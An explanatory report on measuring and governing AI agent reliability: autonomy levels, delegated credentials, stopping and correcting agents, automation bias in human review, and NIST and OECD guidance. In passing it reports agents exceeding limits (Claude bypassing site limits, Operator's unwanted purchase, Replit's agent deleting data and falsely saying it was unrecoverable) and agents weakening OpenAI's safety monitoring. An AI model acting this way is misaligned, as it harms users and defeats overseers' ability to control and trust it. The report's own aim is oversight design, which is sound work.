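Anthropic responded more drastically to its own incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the restriction applies until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring. The drawback is that evaluations without the live web are less like the work many agents do.

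### Levels of autonomy and agent credentials

Several proposals would replace case-by-case decisions with standard levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, which shifts from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer as the agent's autonomy increases. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent could still be given little autonomy.

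OpenAI intended Operator's user to be an approver for purchases, but Fowler ended up as an observer who learned of the purchase from a credit card alert. The levels describe that failure well, but assigning a level to each kind of action is more informative than assigning one to the whole agent. OpenAI let Operator search freely, required confirmation for purchases, required the user to watch on banking sites, and told it to decline some tasks, such as job applications.

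SaaStr suggests giving agents minimal permissions at first and expanding them as the agents prove reliable. This is sensible, but a clean record at one permission level is weak evidence of reliability at the next. If an agent has drafted 300 refunds for approval without a mistake, it probably makes mistakes in fewer than 1% of such drafts, but that record doesn't show how it would handle a failed payment without supervision. After a model update, the old version's record may not justify giving the new version the same permissions.

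Levels and caps work only if other systems can tell which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. If an agent logs in with its owner's password, a shop can't tell the agent from the owner. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. The extension adds credentials that identify the agent, the person it represents and the permissions that person has delegated.

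With such a credential, Fowler could have let Operator search Instacart and fill a basket but not check out. Instacart would have refused the order even if Operator failed to ask for confirmation. Shops would have to offer separate permissions for searching and buying, and they may have little commercial reason to make buying harder.

NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* lists related work on identifying AI agents and authorising their access and actions, intended to produce practical guidelines. NIST describes this work as exploratory, so companies that deploy agents today have to choose their own arrangements.

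### Actions that are permitted but unwanted

Suppose Fowler had let Operator spend up to $50 without asking. The purchase would then have broken no rule, and Operator's rate of out-of-scope actions would have been zero. But the purchase would still have been plainly unwanted, because Fowler had asked for the cheapest eggs and Operator had already seen a dozen at less than half the price.

It seems best to record actions that were permitted but unwanted as failures of the work, along with their cost, and to keep them separate from violations. If every unwanted action counted as a violation, the violation rate would become an ordinary error rate that software could no longer check, because software can compare a price with a cap but can't easily tell what the user would have wanted. But an agent could waste a great deal of money and keep a perfect record if only breaches of written limits were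 counted.

An enforced cap limits the cost of an action whether or not the system made a mistake. The $50 cap would have applied to the eggs whether or not Fowler wanted them, and the airline's $100 cap applies both to refunds that break the policy and to refunds that follow a badly written one.

If the same kind of unwanted action keeps happening, the owner can write a rule against it. For example, a shopping agent's software could reject any purchase that costs more than twice the cheapest option it found. That rule would have blocked the $13.19 eggs, but it would also block some purchases the user wants, such as a better product at a higher price.

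Rules are less practical when the unwanted actions are too varied to list in advance. It may then be easier to remove the permission that makes them possible. For example, the AI Security Institute used to provide internet access as standard in its cyber tests, but ended that practice after Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people.

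## Intervention: whether a system can be stopped and corrected in time

A cap on daily refunds limits how much a faulty agent can cost an airline each day, but the losses continue until someone stops the agent. People can intervene before an action takes effect, as when a supervisor rejects a refund, or afterwards, as when the airline recalls a payment.

### Six steps that can fail separately

A complete intervention has six steps. People or software must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, stop the system, reverse the damage where possible, and get the work going again safely. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next.

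| Step | How it could fail for a refund agent |
|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody looks at Saturday's refund total until Monday |
| Understand | Staff see the high total but blame a storm that cancelled flights |
| Decide | The night shift suspects the agent but has no authority to switch it off |
| Stop | The off switch blocks new cases, but the agent finishes the 200 it has already started |
| Reverse | The recipients have already spent the money |
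| Recover | Staff restart the agent with the same faulty instructions |

In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while driving itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian and sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before it. The test driver had been looking at a phone, and neither the driver nor the software intervened in time.

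In the Replit case, the agent put reversal at risk by wrongly telling Jason Lemkin that the deleted data could not be restored.

If each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole intervention succeeds about 74% of the time. A perfect alarm would raise this to only 77%.

### How many actions get through

The number of actions that a faulty system completes before someone stops it is

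N = r × (a + h)

where r is the number of actions per second, a is the delay before an alert and h is the time a person takes to respond. At one action per second, with a 30-second alert delay and a two-minute human response, 150 actions get through. If each is a wrong refund of $100, the loss would be $15,000, although a daily cap of $12,000 would cut off the payments after two minutes.

The airline could change several parts of this arrangement:

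| Change | Actions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 150 |
| The alert is immediate | 120 |
| The person responds in one minute | 90 |
| The alert pauses the agent automatically | 30 |
| The agent can act only once every ten seconds | 15 |

Better detection alone achieves little here, because the person accounts for 80% of the delay. An automatic pause removes the person from the calculation, leaving them to decide whether the agent should resume. The price is that every false alarm also pauses the agent. (If the airline runs 20 copies of the agent with the same fault, all these numbers are 20 times as large.)

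Another option is to delay the effects. If the payment software holds every refund for five minutes before sending the money, staff can cancel all 150. Few customers would notice the wait. The same delay would be a much bigger problem for an agent that has to book a seat before someone else takes it.

### Measuring intervention

Five measures cover most of what an owner needs to know:

- **Time to stop** is the time from a system's first wrong action to its last. The slowest cases matter most, so an average isn't enough.
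- **Share of failures caught** is the number of failures that someone or something stops before they do harm, divided by all failures.
- **False alarms** are alerts or interventions when nothing was wrong.
- **Share of effects reversed** is how much of the harm people later undo, preferably by value, since recovering 90 small refunds doesn't make up for losing one enormous one.
- **Intervention rate** is the number of interventions per action, task, hour or mile.

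The share of failures caught is the hardest to measure, because the total has to include failures that nobody noticed. An airline can estimate it by auditing a random sample of refunds, or by planting wrong refunds in a test copy of the system and counting how many staff stop.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the system improves. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 refunds a day, 50 of them wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of the wrong refunds and 2% of the right ones. Staff receive 244 alerts, of which 45 are real. If a better agent makes only five wrong refunds a day, staff still receive about 204 alerts, but only four or five are real, so they will probably start to ignore them.

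The owner can measure time to stop by running an unannounced drill in which a test agent misbehaves and the staff on duty have to shut it down. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, which is a good reason to test stopping mechanisms separately.

### What a low intervention rate means

A low intervention rate may mean that the system is dependable or that its supervisor isn't paying attention. Apart from false alarms, the intervention rate equals the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the supervisor catches.

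Suppose one agent fails in 1% of cases and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures, while another fails in 6.6% of cases and its supervisor catches 13.6%. Both supervisors intervene in 0.9% of cases, so the intervention rate doesn't distinguish the two deployments, even though the first lets through one failure per 1,000 cases and the second lets through 57.

Self-driving cars are a hard case for this measure because their records look precise. California has required companies that test such cars to report disengagements, the occasions when the technology fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. In those reports, Zoox had seven times as many disengagements per mile as Waymo. Better technology at Waymo may explain some of the gap, but a company can also lower its rate by choosing easier streets or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over. Waiting longer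 makes testing more dangerous.

Google tried to separate necessary takeovers from cautious ones in its *Self-Driving Car Testing Report on Disengagements of Autonomous Mode* (2015). Its cars drove 424,331 miles on public roads over about 14 months, with 341 reportable disengagements. In 272 of them, the car detected a fault and handed control to the driver. In the other 69, the driver took over to keep the car safe. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13.

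The same record therefore gives one disengagement per 1,200 miles or one avoided collision per 33,000 miles. The second figure is a much better measure of danger, but it depends on Google's assumptions about what other road users would have done. It also leaves out anything a driver failed to notice. An inattentive driver, like the one in Tempe, may have a long record with no interventions until the crash.

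Google DeepMind's figure on its own programmers needs similar care. In October 2026 the company reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A heading in Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes this as partial automation in which "humans remain involved". According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI wrote 91.3% of code changes as of September, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add finished code to a shared codebase) counted as fully autonomous, meaning that they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The 88% figure covers all the other merge requests.

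The figure therefore measures how much people took part and isn't a failure rate. A programmer may give a third instruction because the code is wrong, or because they saw it work and thought of another feature. Some of the 11.9% may also contain mistakes that nobody caught. If the 88% fell to 70% next year, the models might have improved or the programmers might have become more trusting, and DeepMind would have to check the quality of the merged code to tell which.

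### People as supervisors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this in a simulated flight task. Some participants had only the instruments, while others also had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event that the instruments showed, participants with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. The participants with the aid had partly stopped checking the instruments.

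Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The experimenters had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

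This is consistent with the German screening programme, where radiologists found more cancers with AI. An aid that is nearly always right can improve the overall result even if people trust it too much in the few cases where it is wrong. But because of that trust, radiologists can't be relied on to catch the aid's errors.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these repeated requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

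Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

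An automated check, in which a model classifies each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Its performance did not decline as sessions went on.

The human result probably understates how many dangerous commands people would catch on their own projects, because the testers had nothing to lose if the command ran. People who reached 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful. Still, testers who knew they were being evaluated missed six in seven clearly dangerous commands, and the true miss rate would have to be far lower for this kind of review to be dependable.

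Data from ordinary use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission requests, which might be sensible because most commands are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Reading one plan is more interesting than reading dozens of commands, and a plan contains more to disagree with. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips permission checks.

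An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, examined how users' supervision changes with experience. Claude Code then required manual approval of each action by default, according to The Greek Courier's repost of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The Decoder reports that new users nevertheless approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, this share exceeded 40% among users with around 750 sessions, while the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%.

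Experienced users seem to have replaced checking every step with watching and stepping in when needed. This may be better supervision, because they direct their attention where they think it matters. Or they may interrupt because they approved everything in advance and have no other way to correct the agent. The interruption rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't measure how many failures users missed or whether they interrupted before the damage was done. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

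Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, made the general case against repeated approvals in an interview with The Register, saying that people are "not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) gives a fuller account of the interview. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one, and compares them with emergency-room staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

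Brandwine gave no measurements for agents, but the decline in Anthropic's experiment fits the prediction. Amazon's preferred alternative is to give each agent its own identity, narrow permissions and a full log, and to make a named person responsible for what the agent does. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI services and would benefit if customers stopped reviewing every action.

Amazon's practice is less one-sided than the interview suggests. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that in March, three months before the interview, the company increased human involvement after outages on its retail website. The headline links the outages to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. This is consistent with the interview because a person can review a handful of major changes a day much more carefully than hundreds of commands.

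### When a system should hand over

If people can review only a few cases well, the system has to choose the right ones. In principle, it should hand a case to a person when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review:

(chance that the system is wrong) × (loss if it is) × (share of errors the person catches) > cost of review

Suppose a review costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $500. If the reviewer catches every error, the agent should hand over any case with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the threshold rises to about 7%, because the reviewer would miss most wrong refunds.

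The rule requires an estimate of the chance that the system is wrong, and it often fails at this step. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. Its owner can have people redo only 200 cases, and picks those with the lowest reported confidence. How much this helps depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. The table is based on the assumption that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for successes and failures.

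| Discrimination | Failures among the 200 cases handed over | Failure rate in the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no better than chance) | 40 | 20% |
| 0.52 | 43 | 20% |
| 0.72 | 82 | 15% |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 200 | 0% |

The two middle rows use the τ-bench scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. Even at 0.72, well over half of the agent's failures would never reach a reviewer, so the arrangement would fail even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

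It therefore makes sense to add triggers that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as a large payment, an irreversible action or a tool that keeps returning errors. Claude Code has a trigger of this kind. When the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. This brings in a person when the agent is plainly stuck, though possibly late in a long session, when the testers in Anthropic's experiment were at their worst. (A user who has not seen a request for two hours might pay more attention to one than a user who has just approved 50, but the experiment didn't test that.)

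The person also needs time and information to take over. A driver needs about a second to take the wheel, and a car at 25 miles an hour travels 11 metres in that time. An airline employee who takes over a half-finished rebooking needs to know which seats the agent has released and whether it has charged the card. An agent should therefore stop where waiting does no harm, for example before it cancels the old flight rather than after cancelling it but before booking the new one.

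### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also remain aware of the tendency toward automation bias.

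These requirements have the same postponed dates as the record-keeping duties, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I.

Article 14 covers most of the six steps but sets no figures for how quickly a person must be able to stop a system or what share of failures they must catch. That is understandable in a law that covers both exam grading and medical devices, since a delay that is safe in grading could be fatal with a medical device. But a company could install a stop button, train its staff about automation bias and still have supervisors who miss most failures, because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it much.

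For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because an error that looks right to one person tends to look right to another.

### Whether a human in the loop makes an unreliable system acceptable

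Human review, a common defense of unreliable systems, reduces failures only by the share that the reviewer catches. If a system fails at rate f and the reviewer catches a share c of the failures, the remaining rate is f × (1 − c). To reduce a 5% failure rate to 0.1%, the reviewer has to catch 98% of failures. A reviewer who catches 13.6% reduces the same 5% rate only to 4.3%.

Adding a person to an automated check may not help much either. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six dangerous commands that the check had allowed. Together, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The check also initially missed 12% of the synthetic examples that the safety company Apollo Research used to attack it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

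The defence can still work when a programmer runs good tests on an assistant's code, because the tests provide evidence besides the code itself and the programmer can discard code that fails them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with its experiment if such changes are rare and the reviewer has a stake in them, although Anthropic didn't measure how many bad changes reviewers catch under those conditions.

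Human review is weakest when the reviewer sees only what the agent shows, has seconds to decide, and can't undo a mistake. The supervisor who approved the $620 refund to the wrong card saw only the amount on the screen, so closer attention would not have caught the error. In such a case, the reviewer may mainly serve to give the company someone to blame. Hembree reports that IBM has called this "liability laundering".

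The airline can test how well its own supervisor catches errors by adding a few wrong refunds to the supervisor's queue each month, with the payments disabled, and counting how many the supervisor rejects. If the supervisor rejects only one in seven, the agent has to be almost reliable enough to work alone.

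## What NIST and OECD lifecycle guidance asks for

NIST and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publish widely used official guidance on managing AI systems over their lifecycle, from design through testing and use to retirement. Both ask organisations to make sure that a system works dependably and that people can stop it, but they leave almost all the figures to the organisation. For example, an airline that plants wrong refunds in a supervisor's queue can measure what share of them the supervisor rejects, but it still has to decide what share is enough.

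### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It sorts the work into four functions. For an airline with a refund agent, they would look roughly like this:

- Govern: the airline sets its policies, trains its staff and decides who is responsible for the agent, including who may switch it off.
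- Map: it writes down what the agent is for, who will use it, what could go wrong and how much risk is acceptable.
- Measure: it tests the agent before release and regularly afterwards.
- Manage: it decides whether to go ahead, deals with the most serious risks first and prepares for failures.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks these functions down into 72 outcomes that an organisation can aim for. They aren't a checklist, and an organisation may select only some of them. Seven bear most directly on a system in operation:

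- MEASURE 2.3: the organisation measures performance and demonstrates it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)".
- MEASURE 2.4: it monitors how the system and its components behave in production.
- MEASURE 2.5: it demonstrates that the system is "valid and reliable" and documents how far this holds beyond the conditions of development.
- MEASURE 2.6: it evaluates safety regularly, keeps the remaining risk within its own tolerance and shows that the system can fail safely. Its safety metrics reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response times for failures.
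- MAP 3.5: it defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight.
- MANAGE 2.4: it has the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that strays from its intended use, and people know that this is their job.
- MANAGE 4.1: it carries out a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeals and overrides, incident response, recovery, changes to the system and decommissioning.

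These provisions cover some of the failures described earlier. A hospital that followed MEASURE 2.3 would have tested Epic's sepsis model on its own patients before relying on the company's figures. MANAGE 2.4 applies to the night-shift staff who suspect a problem with the refund agent but have no authority to switch it off.

The wording is broad, however. NIST doesn't define "similar" conditions, and MEASURE 2.3 allows qualitative measures as well as numbers. An airline could test its agent on polite, complete requests written by its own staff and call that similar to real use. MEASURE 2.6 comes closest to naming a metric for intervention because it mentions response times, but it doesn't say how short they should be. To assess human oversight under MAP 3.5, one airline might plant wrong refunds to see whether staff catch them, while another might have a manager reread the procedure once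 a year.

Traceability and authority limits get less attention. None of the 72 outcomes mentions event logs or an agent's permissions. MEASURE 2.8 covers examining risks to transparency and accountability, and MAP 3.3 covers documenting the scope of application, which describes what a system is for but not what its accounts let it do. Even if Jason Lemkin had written a flawless scope for Replit's agent, the agent would still have had direct access to the live database. The gap is understandable because the framework dates from January 2023, when few AI systems acted on outside systems by themselves.

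NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use, and that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement and does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. In the playbook that accompanies the framework, NIST suggests comparing a system's performance before and after deployment. This directly checks the gap between benchmark accuracy and deployed accuracy, but organisations can skip a suggested action even more easily than one of the framework's outcomes.

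In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", which NIST's recent notices seem to use in place of "AI". The diagram with the announcement still shows the same four functions. According to *Manage*, a page of NIST's playbook, the suggested actions will change only after the framework does.

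### Benchmark practice and the Princeton letter

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft, written by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), collects voluntary practices for testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. The practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI accepts that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective, but considers them particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

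In March, Princeton University sent CAISI a letter asking it to treat reliability as an objective in its own right, alongside capability. The draft presents the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas the Princeton group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement. It also asked NIST to recommend that evaluators

- disturb the tasks in the same three ways as the group's own study, and report how much performance changes
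- ask the agent for its confidence and compare this with the results
- report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, as well as averages
- release transcripts
- say whether a claim is about a system that works under human review or one that works alone, since 90% accuracy might be enough for the first and not for the second.

According to the letter, faulty answer keys can make agents look overconfident, because correct answers given with high confidence are marked wrong. When the Princeton group removed faulty tasks from τ-bench, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

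These requests would make benchmarks much more informative, but also more expensive. Running each of 100 tasks five times under normal conditions and once under each of three disturbances takes 800 runs, instead of 100 for running each task once. That is a lot to ask of the organisations CAISI had in mind, which may have chosen a benchmark because they couldn't afford anything else. They could compromise by running all 100 tasks once and repeating 20 of them four more times, which takes 180 runs and gives at least a rough idea of how erratic the agent is.

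The letter uses "reliability" only in the narrow sense. Even if NIST granted every request in it, an airline could not learn from the benchmark practices whether its staff can stop the agent or how much the agent can spend.

### Monitoring after release

CAISI turned to systems already in use with three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, combined what the participants said with a review of 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

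- functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended
- operations, or whether the infrastructure provides consistent service
- human factors, or how people and the system interact
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts, such as effects on human flourishing.

Most of the document lists unsolved problems. Participants said there were no trusted standards to monitor against, companies had little incentive to report incidents, and they often didn't know what to monitor. For functionality, they lacked performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Correct answers were often late, costly or unavailable, and drift was hard to detect. Logs were scattered across systems, which would make something like the $620 refund hard to reconstruct.

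These are the views of practitioners and researchers, so they show what people find difficult but not how often monitoring fails. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. The experiments on automation bias and approval fatigue suggest that the participants were right to worry about it.

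Some of the problems on the list don't need new research. An airline that knows its baseline error rate can set a deviation threshold with ordinary statistics. Suppose the refund agent normally gets 0.5% of refunds wrong and staff audit a random 1,000 each week. They should find about five wrong refunds. If the error rate hasn't changed, they will still find ten or more by chance in about 3% of weeks, so an alarm set at ten would go off falsely once or twice a year. If the error rate doubled to 1%, the alarm would have about a 54% chance of going off in any given week and about a 90% chance of going off within three weeks.

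Paying for this audit is the harder problem. At $5 a review, it costs $5,000 a week. An airline that audits only 200 refunds a week should expect to find one wrong refund, and might set the alarm at four wrong refunds to keep false alarms to about 2% of weeks. It would then have only about a 14% chance of noticing a doubled error rate in any given week. NIST lists how often to monitor among its open questions, and the answer clearly depends on how much a few more weeks of undetected errors would cost.

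Monitoring also covers only the first of the six steps in an intervention, noticing that something is wrong. NIST addressed the later steps in a May 2026 workshop on managing incidents, which had more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) announces the resulting report and lists future work, including updated guidelines for responding to incidents, better collection of evidence, and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Clearer responsibilities might have helped in the Medicare case, where almost 36 hours passed before anyone noticed OpenAI's report of the breach.

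NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) gives organisations a method for designing their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method has four stages and starts from what the organisation wants to find out. The resulting assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes a worked example, and the method is meant to suit everything from statistical models to agents.

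An airline could use such a method to combine a week of simulated requests with an unannounced shutdown drill, which no standard benchmark contains. However, the results of a custom assessment cannot be compared with anyone else's. Another airline may define a wrong refund differently in its own assessment, and a supplier that sells to both may have to pass two sets of tests.

### The OECD's principles and due diligence steps

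The OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, are shorter and more general. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. If a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override it, repair it or decommission it safely.

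Under the OECD's accountability principle, organisations and individuals are answerable for the proper functioning of AI systems, according to their roles. They should also ensure traceability, including of datasets, processes and decisions made during the lifecycle, so that people can analyse a system's outputs and answer questions about them. Unlike NIST's 72 outcomes, the principle explicitly mentions traceability. But an organisation could take "decisions" to mean only those made by the people who built the system. To explain the $620 refund, the airline needs records of both the staff's edit to the instructions and the agent's search.

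The OECD divides the lifecycle into planning and design, collecting and processing data, building or adapting a model, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. These stages often overlap or repeat. NIST based its lifecycle diagram on an earlier OECD version and changed it slightly to emphasise testing throughout. The OECD's 2023 report *Advancing Accountability in AI* organises risk management into defining the context, assessing risks, treating them and governing the whole process. These activities are similar to NIST's four functions.

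In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies to AI the six steps it recommends for responsible business in general. A company should

1. build responsible conduct into its policies and management systems
2. identify and assess actual and potential harms
3. stop, prevent or reduce them
4. track whether its measures work
5. communicate what it has done
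6. provide remedies, or cooperate in them, where appropriate.

The last step includes remedying the harm to the people affected as well as repairing the system. When the airline discovers that it has sent a customer's $620 to a stranger, restoring the deleted line in the agent's instructions prevents a repeat of the error, but the airline still needs to get the money to the customer.

The table lists the most relevant provisions for each of the four components of operational reliability. The last column gives examples of figures that an organisation must choose for itself.

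| Component | NIST framework | OECD principles | Figures left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable performance | MEASURE 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5: test in similar conditions, monitor in production, demonstrate reliability | Function appropriately in normal and adverse conditions | Highest acceptable failure rate, number of trials |
| Traceability | MEASURE 2.8: examine risks to transparency and accountability | Traceability of datasets, processes and decisions | Share of actions with complete records, how long to keep them |
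| Authority limits | MAP 3.3: document the scope of application | Safeguards against use outside the intended purpose | Caps on each action and on the total |
| Intervention | MAP 3.5, MANAGE 2.4 and 4.1: human oversight, deactivation, override and recovery | Override, repair or decommission safely | Time to stop, share of failures caught |

### One agent through the lifecycle

The provisions are easier to judge when an organisation has to produce evidence that it meets them. Suppose the airline is introducing its refund agent and follows the OECD's stages in order.

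During planning, the organization writes down what counts as a failure and how often each kind is acceptable. It might accept a wrong amount in one refund out of 200 but a payment to the wrong person in no more than one out of 1,000. It also sets the $100 cap on each refund and the $12,000 daily cap, and names the people on each shift who can switch the agent off. The evidence from this stage is a dated document, so that reviewers can check that the thresholds were set before testing, since people who choose them after seeing the results tend to pick ones the system has already met.

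At the data stage, the airline should show that its test cases resemble real requests. Suppose 2% of past requests matched more than one customer profile, as the request behind the $620 error did. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain about 60 of them. If the agent handled all 60 correctly, its failure rate on such requests could still plausibly be as high as 5%, by the rule of three. The airline should therefore test extra cases of this kind and weight the results by how often they occur in real use.

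When developers adapt the model, they record the versions of the model, instructions and tools, along with every permission the agent has. They also check that the payment software enforces the $100 cap.

The organization then has to gather test evidence for the thresholds. By the rule of three, showing that the agent sends no more than one payment in 1,000 to the wrong person takes about 3,000 separate cases without such an error. The organization repeats some cases and rewords others to measure consistency and robustness. It also tests its staff by timing a shutdown and counting how many planted errors the supervisor rejects. A benchmark report from the agent's supplier would not include these staff results.

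At deployment, a named manager compares the results with the thresholds and records the decision to go ahead, along with any threshold the agent failed to meet. The airline might start by giving the agent a tenth of its refund requests, so that an error missed in testing affects fewer customers.

Once the agent is in operation, the airline uses the weekly audit to check whether the agent's accuracy matches the test results, and compares refund records with the payment system to find what share of refunds have complete records. After every change to the model or its instructions, the airline repeats the tests that the change could affect. It also records when staff noticed each incident, stopped the agent and told the customer.

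Retirement is easy to neglect because by then people are focused on the replacement. The airline has to finish or hand over open cases, cancel the agent's credentials and check that they no longer work, since an unused agent that can still reach the payment system poses a risk with no benefit. The airline should also keep the logs for at least as long as customers can dispute a refund.

None of this evidence requires new science, and the provisions arguably call for most of it. But the airline has to supply all the numbers, and another airline could satisfy the same provisions with far less evidence.

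### Guidance without pass marks

If a second airline wrote a policy on human oversight, described its agent's performance as "good in realistic conditions" and installed an untested off switch, it could truthfully say that it follows the NIST framework too. A customer or regulator who knew only that both airlines follow the framework would learn almost nothing about which agent is more dependable.

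NIST acknowledges that using the framework won't by itself give organisations the right incentives. Other incentives are weak too. One participant in the NIST workshops said that companies won't build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Other participants mentioned competitive pressure and the cost of comprehensive monitoring. An airline that does the work described above bears the whole cost, and a careless competitor can make the same claim after spending much less.

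The main defence of guidance without pass marks is that acceptable performance depends on the use. A 1% error rate would be excellent for film recommendations, tolerable for small refunds that the airline can correct, and disastrous for drug doses. Any single limit would be either too strict for film recommendations or too loose for drug doses. NIST calls acceptable risk "highly contextual" and leaves organisations to set a reasonable tolerance where no established guidelines exist.

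This is a good argument against one limit for everything, but not against limits in general. Princeton University points to aviation, where aircraft systems must meet different reliability targets depending on how serious a failure would be. Guidance for refund agents could do the same, with a loose target for wrong amounts under $100, a stricter one for payments to strangers, and a very strict one for leaked customer records. If the target for leaks were one in 100,000, an airline would need 300,000 trials without a leak to show that its agent met it. In practice, the airline would have to block the agent's access to most records. Targets based on severity would therefore also lead owners to use enforced limits where testing can't provide enough evidence.

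Another defence is that it's too early. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be adequate in a year. Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. Both concerns apply to any official score for agent reliability. The Princeton group had to correct its formula for outcome consistency within months, and an official standard based on the first version would have been awkward to change.

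They apply much less to simple facts about a deployment, such as how long staff take to stop an agent, what share of its actions have complete records, how many planted errors a supervisor catches and whether the payment software rejects a $101 refund. These measures will mean the same thing after the next model release. People can still game them, for instance by announcing the shutdown drill in advance, but a standard procedure can rule out the obvious tricks.

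NIST could therefore specify now how to measure and report these facts, and let each organisation or sector set the acceptable levels. The two airlines could still choose different limits, but the second would have to report that it had never timed a shutdown, and its customers could take that into account.
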